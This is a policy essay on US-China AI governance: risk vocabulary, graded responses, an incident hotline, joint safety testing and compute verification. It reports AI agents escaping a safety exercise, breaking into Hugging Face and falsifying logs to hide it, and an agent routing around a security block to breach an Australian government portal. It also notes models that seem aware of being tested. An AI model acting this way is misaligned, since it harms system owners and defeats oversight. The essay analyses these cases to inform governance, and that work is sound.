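On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. This creates another problem, because AI researchers were already using "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. The signatories of a 2025 open letter wanted to prohibit that technology, and Zeng Yi meant the same thing when he argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should be the top priority. When American officials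 talk about an "SI incident", they presumably mean an incident with any AI system, but a lawyer could argue that the term covers only systems that do not exist yet.

Negotiators can avoid most of this by describing events without evaluative words. Both governments would understand "a model entered a computer system without the owner's permission" in roughly the same way, but they would interpret "a model behaved unsafely" differently.

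Unofficial groups have worked on vocabulary for years. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and that each side has published three reports on AI terms. These are "track two" talks, in which experts meet without government authority. Their work gives officials definitions to start from, but officials have no obligation to use them.

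### Red lines or graded responses

Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In September 2026, shortly after the Washington summit, he argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He would rather the two countries adjust their response as the risk changes, according to 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a South Korean article that credits the *South China Morning Post*.

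Liu's starting point is a common language of risk that governments, companies and researchers can all use. He wants the two countries to settle at least these questions:

- At what level does a model's autonomous behaviour become dangerous?
- Which behaviours count as a security incident?
- As risk grows, when should a developer slow or stop training?

They would not need to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters. The minimum arrangements for managing risk should survive even if technological competition gets worse. Liu also wants governments to supervise frontier companies more closely and American companies, whose best models are mostly closed, to lead in disclosing risks.

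The table gives an invented example of how graded responses could work. The levels are not Liu's.

| Level | What the model does | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries to get around a restriction inside a closed test | The developer records it and fixes the problem |
| 2 | Enters an outside system without permission | The developer tells its government, which warns the government of the country affected |
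| 3 | Copies itself to servers beyond the developer's control, or damages critical infrastructure | The developer shuts the model down and stops training, and the two leaders speak |

A fixed red line would cover only the bottom row, or perhaps the bottom two. If it is worded precisely, everyone can see when somebody has broken it. A government that wants to move the line has to do so openly. But if negotiators set it too high, years of warning signs will trigger no response. Ordinary models will cross a line that is too low, and governments will stop taking it seriously.

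Grading deals with the warning signs, but governments may grade in their own interest. A government whose leading company has just had an accident will be tempted to call it level 1, and its rival will be tempted to call it level 3. An article in China-US Focus proposes a joint committee of officials and outside experts to maintain and update a list of risk indicators, including dangerous autonomy and power-seeking. Such a committee could at least make it more embarrassing for governments to give self-serving grades. Liu's third question is much harder than the other two, because stopping training costs money and may mean losing a technological lead, and the companies have already retreated from their own promises to pause.

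The two approaches can be combined. Human control over nuclear launch works well as a fixed line because nobody expects to revise it. Grades are better suited to the behaviour of AI agents, since an incident that seems alarming today may be a routine test result next year. Liu may also prefer flexibility for political as well as scientific reasons, because it would leave China, like the United States, with fewer absolute commitments to keep.

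### The US-China dialogue, from May to November 2026

Until 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held only one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks, but Bessent ruled out slowing down. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes this remark in arguing that the US should talk to China anyway.

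The Washington summit later that month produced two announcements, both reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council evidently preferred "AI". The accounts otherwise match closely, and both describe an agreement to create a channel, with no rules for using it.

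The governments gave different reasons for talking. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Bessent emphasised threats. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

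It is unclear whether the incident channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was. But on 19 November Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials would settle the details in the coming days. Rudd may have been describing informal contacts or been too optimistic.

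Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to China's Xinhua news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

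These statements are less contradictory than they sound. Trump seems to object to rules from international bodies, but he has shown that he likes making deals with Xi in person. If so, a list of dangers that the two leaders agree between themselves is more likely to succeed than one negotiated at the United Nations, the forum China says it prefers. It would also be more fragile, because it would depend on the two men staying on good terms. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

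Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought after September that such limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported his remarks.

### The reported understanding on military decisions

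Bessent revealed the most concrete result of the Shenzhen meeting in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Only the American side has described this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and Xinhua's, which reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention military decisions. China's official record of the meeting is short. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a commitment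 than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, although it would cover much more.

Bessent's two phrases also describe different rules. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone that chooses its own route, while a rule about "major" actions might allow that drone to choose its own target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

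A case that CNN reported in September shows why human participation alone may not help much. During a patrol on the high seas, the US military began preparing to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer then checked the report more closely and discovered that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. Humans were involved throughout, so the operation would have satisfied Bessent's rule even if the officer had not checked. A useful rule would have to require that the person deciding knows which information came from AI and has time to question it.

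The Chinese and US militaries are both trying to save time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. The Pentagon has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

### The agent incidents and the parts of an incident channel

An AI warning line came to seem urgent because agents broke into computer systems without any human ordering them to. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. This was the escape OpenAI disclosed that month. Veja also mentions intrusions by OpenAI agents into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, and similar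 reports from other laboratories.

Suppose that the 700 agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead. Chinese investigators would have found a coordinated attack from American servers with falsified logs, and might reasonably have suspected American intelligence. An incident channel would let Washington explain quickly what had happened. It needs several parts:

1. Detection. The developer or the victim notices the incident and works out which model caused it.
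2. Domestic reporting. The developer tells its own government, ideally under a law with a deadline.
3. Threshold. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell the other country.
4. Notification. A designated office sends its counterpart a message, such as what happened, when, to which systems, and whether it is still going on.
5. Reply. The recipient confirms that it has the message, protects its systems, asks questions and, with luck, does not retaliate.
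6. Protection of secrets. Both sides limit what a message reveals and what the recipient may do with it.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. Neither has one that clearly fits, because California's reporting law is a state law and China's reporting requirement covers unlawful content. Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, and thinks its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

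Experts already disagree about the threshold for sending a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, which officials would be more likely to read. With Triolo's, officials would learn of incidents before they became disasters, and staff would get regular practice.

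Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. A message is therefore convincing only if it contains something the recipient can check, such as the addresses the agents used or a record of their activity. This is the information a company or an intelligence agency will least want to share.

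### The record of the Moscow-Washington hotline

OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, has compared the idea to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is useful, although the red telephone was actually an encrypted telegraph link. American and Soviet negotiators agreed in June 1963 to set it up, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between the two leaders. It began operating that August.

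The hotline's best-known success came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why. Soviet forces could watch the aircraft and see whether they did what Johnson had said. In December 1979 the equipment worked just as well, but the hotline achieved much less. President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter publicly dismissed as untrue.

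An AI channel would lack some of the conditions that helped in 1967. Johnson knew where his aircraft were. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). A foreign government also cannot watch an AI agent from a ship, as it could watch aircraft.

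A warning system also needs someone on the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular messages about minor incidents would be one way to form that habit, which is another reason to set a low threshold for reporting.

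### An Australian case that the channel would have missed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data when a security measure blocked it. The agent found another route and broke into a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this during a review in August, told the Australian government by email on 10 September and apologised publicly on 28 September. The dates come from CCTV, China's state broadcaster, which has an interest in embarrassing an American company, but VOA and Veja also report the breach.

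Detection was too slow. Even if the agent entered on the last day of June and OpenAI noticed on the first day of August, a hotline could not have helped during that month because nobody had anything to report. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to send its email, depending on when in August it made the discovery. A reporting rule could shorten this second delay. OpenAI had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body, and under California's 15-day rule, if it applied at all, the report would have gone to California officials.

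The same intrusion into a Chinese portal would have counted as an incident under Triolo's threshold. Nobody has reported serious physical or economic harm from it, so Chan's harm-based threshold would probably have excluded it, even though CCTV calls it the first case in the world of an AI system breaking into a government system on its own.

The notification came from a company, which can email a friendly government about a mistake without causing a crisis. But an email from OpenAI to a Chinese ministry, sent months after OpenAI's agent had taken internal files, could cause one. Chinese officials would want to know what the American government had known, and only that government could answer.

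The recipient also needs details. The Australian agency would need to know how the agent got in, which files it opened and what it tried to write, so that it could close the hole and find out whether anything had changed. Australia could share its side of the investigation with an American company fairly comfortably. China would be reluctant to confirm to Washington which weaknesses in a government network were real, and OpenAI would be reluctant to tell Beijing exactly what its agents could do. The American and Chinese governments could agree in advance on a minimum message listing the affected system, the dates and the addresses used, and leave the rest to technical staff.

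None of this would have helped Australia, because the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create connects only Washington and Beijing. Neither announcement in September mentioned warning a third country. The same gap would exist if a Chinese AI agent entered a hospital network in Brazil or a French company's agent caused trouble in Japan. A dangerous flaw in a widely used base model would be worse. If Alibaba found one in Qwen and China told only the United States, the governments that had built national models on Qwen would keep using the flawed version.

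A separate hotline between every pair of governments would be clumsy, since twenty governments would need 190 lines, each with its own threshold and staff. The Chinese expert who wanted a short list of dangers also warned against letting AI governance become a closed club of a few technological powers. Leaving other countries out of incident warnings would be impractical as well as unfair, because an agent looking for health data could target a country that has no hotline.

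## Joint safety research and testing between countries

An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Governments could also work together to find dangerous flaws beforehand, but doing so may help a rival make its AI more powerful as well as safer.

Rival countries shared safety technology during the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this case and examines what AI researchers could share on similar terms.

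### What rivals can study without arming each other

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, improved both safety and performance.
- The rival may gain more than its partner does, which matters most to the country in the lead.
- Joint work may expose other secrets. A study of how AI could attack a country's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks.
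- A hostile partner may use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or a partner sabotages the checking tools | Easier to share |
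| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country bends the standard to suit its own companies | Easier to share |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build harmful systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | A joint test of hacking ability | Testing methods help a rival improve its own models | Harder |

By this reasoning, protocols look safest, because countries can write down what they all already know without revealing secrets or accessing each other's models. Verification research, which would help countries check each other's compliance, is also fairly safe because it mostly confirms claims that developers have already made.

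A shared computing cluster may be the riskiest area for cooperation because the chips used for safety experiments can also be used to develop dangerous systems, though Bucknall and colleagues don't name a riskiest area. Evaluations carry a subtler risk because testers use "elicitation", meaning techniques that draw out a model's best performance, to find out the worst it can do. Researchers once found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its answers, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A government that shows a rival how to get the most out of a model on hacking tasks may also help that rival hack.

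The paper assesses only the risks of cooperation, so it can rate an area favourably because cooperating there is harmless, even if doing so is not very useful. Two of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and they are probably more sympathetic to cooperation than the officials who would have to approve it.

### Evaluations with the models of 2026

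Experience with newer models partly supports the April 2025 verdict on evaluations, but suggests that "evaluations" is too broad a category. Z.ai and Anthropic already use the same public hacking benchmark, CyberGym, without needing to share information with each other. Running the same public benchmark in two countries is about as safe as agreeing on a protocol.

Anthropic's weapons tests would be much harder to share. Some of them used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, and it is hard to imagine the US government letting a Chinese institute have those. Unfortunately, the tests that are most useful for assessing catastrophic risk are often the most dangerous for rivals to share.

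In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, with no hostile partner involved. The four risks don't cover this danger, since Bucknall and colleagues worried that a partner might tamper with a model or the testing system. Institutes that test strong agents together would therefore need to agree in advance on how to contain them, who can shut them down, and who warns anyone they attack.

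### The steps of a joint test

The best evidence on joint testing comes from an international network of government institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 with a pilot, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1.

Two larger exercises followed in 2025, one on safety in different languages and one on AI agents. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the first in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the second in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Both exercises followed roughly the same steps:

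1. The institutes choose the tasks. The multilingual exercise took 699 prompts from public datasets, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
2. They translate the tasks, using both people and software, and native speakers check the results. For agents they also have to translate tools, the simulated programs that an agent can use. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent may fail for a reason that has nothing to do with safety.
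3. The lead institute runs the models. Singapore did this on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing setup affected the answers.
4. Another AI model grades the results. For the agents, it sees every step the agent took as well as the final answer.
5. Native speakers grade the same results, following a common guide. Where a person and the AI grader disagree, the person's grade counts. In the agent exercise Singapore kept the AI grades off the main grading sheet, because people had complained in the previous round that seeing them could influence their judgement.
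6. The institutes compare languages, models and graders, and each writes about the languages it graded.

The main results were as follows.

| | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Singapore, with Japan; Britain for a separate cybersecurity part | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Models | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |
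| Tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average share of acceptable or safe results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI and human graders | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one grader, 23–41% for the other |

The figures in the last three rows leave out the cybersecurity parts.

### What differed between languages

The multilingual exercise covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but Vij and colleagues report that results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. But on privacy, one model did about 14 percent worse in English than in its best other language.

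The AI grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0 percent). Its most common mistake was accepting an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

Some of the differences came from the tests themselves. Canada's graders judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to make the model infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. A test that spans China, India and the Gulf would have many more such problems.

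A newer experiment, reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), also found a gap between languages. Researchers gave a small Llama model 75 harmful prompts in each language and got no unsafe answers in English, but 35 out of 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. But the researchers relied on machine translation and an AI grader, and the network's exercises suggest that AI graders are least reliable in languages like these.

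The agent exercise dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Seah and colleagues found no consistent ranking of languages. English did slightly better overall, but only because of the larger model.

The low scores for agents don't measure danger alone, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of harmless tasks. A few agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently outside one. Each result comes from a single run.

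Seah and colleagues present the exercise mainly as practice in testing methods. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed it with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), in which they tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

### Dropping "safety" and writing guidance

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a change of focus and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

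The members published their first agreed principles in February 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They left open how much testers should reveal about dangerous capabilities, how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it, and whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

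These principles are sensible, but they would apply equally well to tests of harmless abilities such as arithmetic. None of them specifies a level of danger at which anyone should act.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It explains how to choose an existing benchmark, get the best performance from a model, run the test and look for errors. It also recommends that testers who use an AI grader check its grades against human ones on a representative sample.

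The guidance leaves out tests of agents, deliberate attacks on safeguards, and experiments on how much a model helps people do something harmful. These methods matter most for catastrophic risk. The network intends to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### China's absence and what stands in for it

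China, India and the Gulf states are not members of the network. American policy is one obstacle to Chinese membership. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, states that American participation aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The statement does not name China, but Chinese officials would understand it as a reference to their country. Another obstacle is China's preference for the United Nations.

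In February 2025, Chinese organisations created the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to represent Chinese AI safety work internationally. A foreign institute that wanted a joint test would still have to find out which member would run the models and who could approve releasing the results.

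The Singapore Consensus is the closest thing to a shared research plan. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, where more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on priorities for technical safety research. They grouped these under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release. The document shows that experts from rival countries can agree on what to study, but it provides no money or computers for joint research, and no government has to follow it.

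Unofficial exchanges fill some of the gap. At a meeting in Venice, the International Dialogues on AI Safety recommended joint research on verification. Ordinary academic collaboration may matter more. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers have no foreign authors. China and the United States also contributed to the 2024 interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety.

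None of these activities involves Chinese and American institutes running the same test on the same models. Bessent expects an exchange between the two governments on pre-release testing. That could lead to a shared test, but so far it is only a topic for discussion.

### Leaks, legitimacy and lack of force

The risk of leaks is a good argument against some tests. Elicitation methods can improve a rival's models, and a reliable score for a dangerous skill gives a developer a target to train towards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, Canada's institute has proposed that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as weapons questions and successful jailbreaks.

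The network has in effect accepted part of this answer. Its July guidance includes advice on elicitation that anyone can read, including people in China, so ten governments presumably consider the general techniques safe to share. But Canada's rule is harder to apply between rivals. If Britain told China that a Chinese model had failed a secret biology test, China would have little reason to believe it. Researchers have built early versions of systems that can run a test while keeping its questions private, and these systems might eventually help.

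Joint tests can also give a government or company legitimacy it doesn't deserve. A developer could present its participation as proof that its model is safe, much as Z.ai and Mistral could advertise the Seoul commitments they signed but have not kept. The network's multilingual report avoids this by naming the two models without identifying which result belongs to which. Neither Mistral nor Google can advertise the 85.1 percent score, but a ministry choosing between their models also can't tell which one scored 73.7 percent. Publishing results by name would be better, since developers could then claim only what their scores support.

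Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) are concerned about the legitimacy of the tests themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, they examined what each member did in the network's three exercises. The lead institutes also ran the models each time. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them, and there is no record that Kenya had the chance to run them itself. There is no record of Canada running models either, and Canada is much richer, so poverty is not the whole explanation. The published reports do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Still, Hindi and Telugu were among the languages in which AI graders did worst, and the network tested both without an Indian member. An Indian official could reasonably object to foreigners deciding whether a model is safe in Hindi.

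The third complaint is that the results bind nobody, and it is true that no member has promised to act on them. But rules depend on measurements, and governments that use different tests will struggle to agree on a common rule. The EU's code of practice already gives the network's methods one route into law. It requires tests of the riskiest models to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance could help a company or regulator meet that requirement. Governments can also use test results when they decide which models to buy. Both uses depend on tests of current models with results that name the models, which neither of the 2025 exercises provided.

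### A first test with Chinese, Gulf and Indian developers

No joint test has yet included institutes and developers from China, the Gulf and India, but the network's experience suggests what the first one would need.

Joint testing should start with open-weight models, so that every institute can run them on its own computers and nobody can withdraw them halfway through. Closed American models would be a poor choice, because another order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would presumably shut out all foreign testers during a test. Alibaba's Qwen and the Emirates' K2-Think would make a useful pair. K2-Think is built on Qwen, so testing both would show whether the Emirati developers had strengthened or weakened the base model's safeguards. The third model would be an Indian one.

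Fraud and data leaks are good first subjects for joint testing. The test tasks already exist, they reveal little of military value, and a Chinese expert has already proposed AI-enabled fraud as a topic for official talks. The organisers should leave out political content. Tests of weapons knowledge would have to wait until the institutes trust each other more.

The test would need at least English, Mandarin, Arabic and Hindi. Neither 2025 exercise included Arabic. Native speakers from more than one country should grade the same answers without knowing which model produced them. If graders in Beijing and Singapore disagree about a Mandarin answer, the organisers should publish the disagreement as a finding. They should also use AI graders from at least two countries and check each one against human graders in every language.

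It would also have to be larger. Seah and colleagues warn that 156 tasks per language are too few for firm statistical conclusions. If the tasks are independent and about half of the results are safe, the difference between two models' safety rates has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 tasks per model in each language. Testing three models in four languages would then produce more than 9,000 results to grade, over three times as many as in the agent exercise. People could grade a sample and leave the rest to AI, but only in languages where the AI grader has proved reliable.

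The participants would also have to share control. Adan and colleagues propose that each should lead at least one part of a test, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models and computing power. Each should be free to publish separately and to keep using the datasets and tools afterwards. For example, India might lead the fraud tasks and the Emirates the data-leak tasks. Singapore might host, because it has run the previous exercises and already brought Chinese and American researchers together. China's association would have to name one institute to run the models and get permission in advance to publish the results, including bad ones, because otherwise the other participants could not tell whether good Chinese results had been selected for publication.

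## Checking that other countries keep their commitments

A joint test covers only the models that developers hand over, and a developer could train a stronger one in secret, so governments also need to verify that others are keeping their commitments. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, everyone may benefit from an agreement and still be tempted to break it secretly. A government that cannot detect cheating therefore has good reason not to sign.

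Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The five-year forecast is less reliable than the assessment of current abilities, because it concerns systems that nobody has built.

### One promise and what it takes to check it

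Suppose several governments promise that no developer under their authority will carry out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations without putting the model through agreed tests. To check this, another government has to know:

- How many AI chips the country has, and where they are. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei know what they have sold, and data-centre operators know what they have installed.
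- What the chips are doing. An operator can see power use and network traffic, but the developer knows best whether a job is training a new model or answering users' questions.
- How large the run is, including any part of it done elsewhere. Often only the developer knows the total.
- Whether the developer ran the agreed tests, and with what results. The developer knows this, as do any outside testers.
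- Whether the tested model is the one that came out of the run. Again, the developer knows.

The developer has most of the information and the strongest motive to hide it.

The size of a run follows from a simple formula, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud companies apply to each customer:

operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips

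If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. With 1,000 chips, it would take almost eight years. Anyone who wants to break the promise quickly therefore needs a lot of expensive hardware, which is why Harack and colleagues consider chips easier to govern than data, algorithms or people.

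### What each method detects

| Method | Detects | Misses | Intrusiveness | Works today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of sites, chips and large runs | Contradictions with other evidence | Whatever the country leaves out | Low | Yes, but weak alone |
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from their declared place | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip computes | Moderate, since it reveals locations | Partly |
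| Data-centre and cloud records | Customers who use a lot of computing | Runs split between providers, and false records | Moderate, since it exposes customers' business | Partly |
| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings and power connections | Small sites, and what the computing is for | Low, and needs no consent | Yes, for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Extra or missing chips, altered equipment | Undeclared sites, and events between visits | High | Yes, at a limited number of sites |
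| Hardware records | The size and content of a run | Chips outside the system, and successful tampering | Low once installed, if the design works | Only on a small scale |
| Staff interviews | Hidden projects and inconsistent stories | What staff don't know or dare not say | High | Yes, but unreliable |

Declarations are useful even though governments can lie in them, because they give inspectors specific claims to check, and a false claim is much harder to explain away than silence. A government can easily show inspectors a data centre, but it is harder to prove that it has no others.

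Chip accounting helps with this because the number of chips is finite, so each chip that inspectors find doing permitted work is one less for a secret project. But the accounts have to be very accurate. If a country has a million of the chips in the example and inspectors account for 97 percent, the missing 30,000 could finish the forbidden run in just over three months. To make a secret run take more than two years, inspectors would have to account for about 99.6 percent.

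Inspectors also have to decide which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards, although Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer cards are nearly as capable. Exempting consumer cards would make an agreement much easier to run but would leave some AI work ungoverned.

Satellites are best at detecting computing concentrated at one site. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 32,000 chips at one site draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But if the chips are split among 33 sites, each site has about 975 chips and draws only about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories do.

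Measuring electricity inside a data centre might reveal more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores whether the current that chips draw matches the work their owner has declared. It cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips that include training hidden within the normal work of serving users, which is the kind of cheating that matters here. Such a sensor needs the owner's consent, so it is more like an inspection than satellite monitoring.

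*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The same paper cites earlier work that considered the most demanding kind of audit not yet feasible. Such an audit combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Inspectors can count chips today, but a determined state could probably deceive them about what those chips do.

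Staff interviews are quick to organise, and an engineer may know about a project that satellites can't detect. But a government can easily coach or threaten its engineers, and an honest engineer may reveal trade secrets along with violations. Harack and colleagues would use interviews as a second line of evidence and would not let an agreement depend on them.

How much invasive monitoring a government will accept depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) makes this point about invasive monitoring in general. Harack and colleagues add that armies will not want a rival to know where all their chips are, since the rival could use that information to choose targets. Building civilian data centres away from military bases would make later inspections easier to accept.

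### Proving the size of a run without revealing the model

Hardware records are the most promising method, because they could show what a chip has computed without letting a foreign inspector read the model. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. While the developer trains a model, trusted hardware turns the code, data and weights into "cryptographic commitments". These are short strings that don't reveal the originals but would come out differently if anyone changed them.
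2. The other government receives the strings and nothing else.
3. Later, the developer loads the originals into a neutral data centre that both governments have built and jointly guard.
4. The centre recomputes the strings. If they match, the developer has supplied the real material.
5. The centre measures the run, tests the model and releases only the results.

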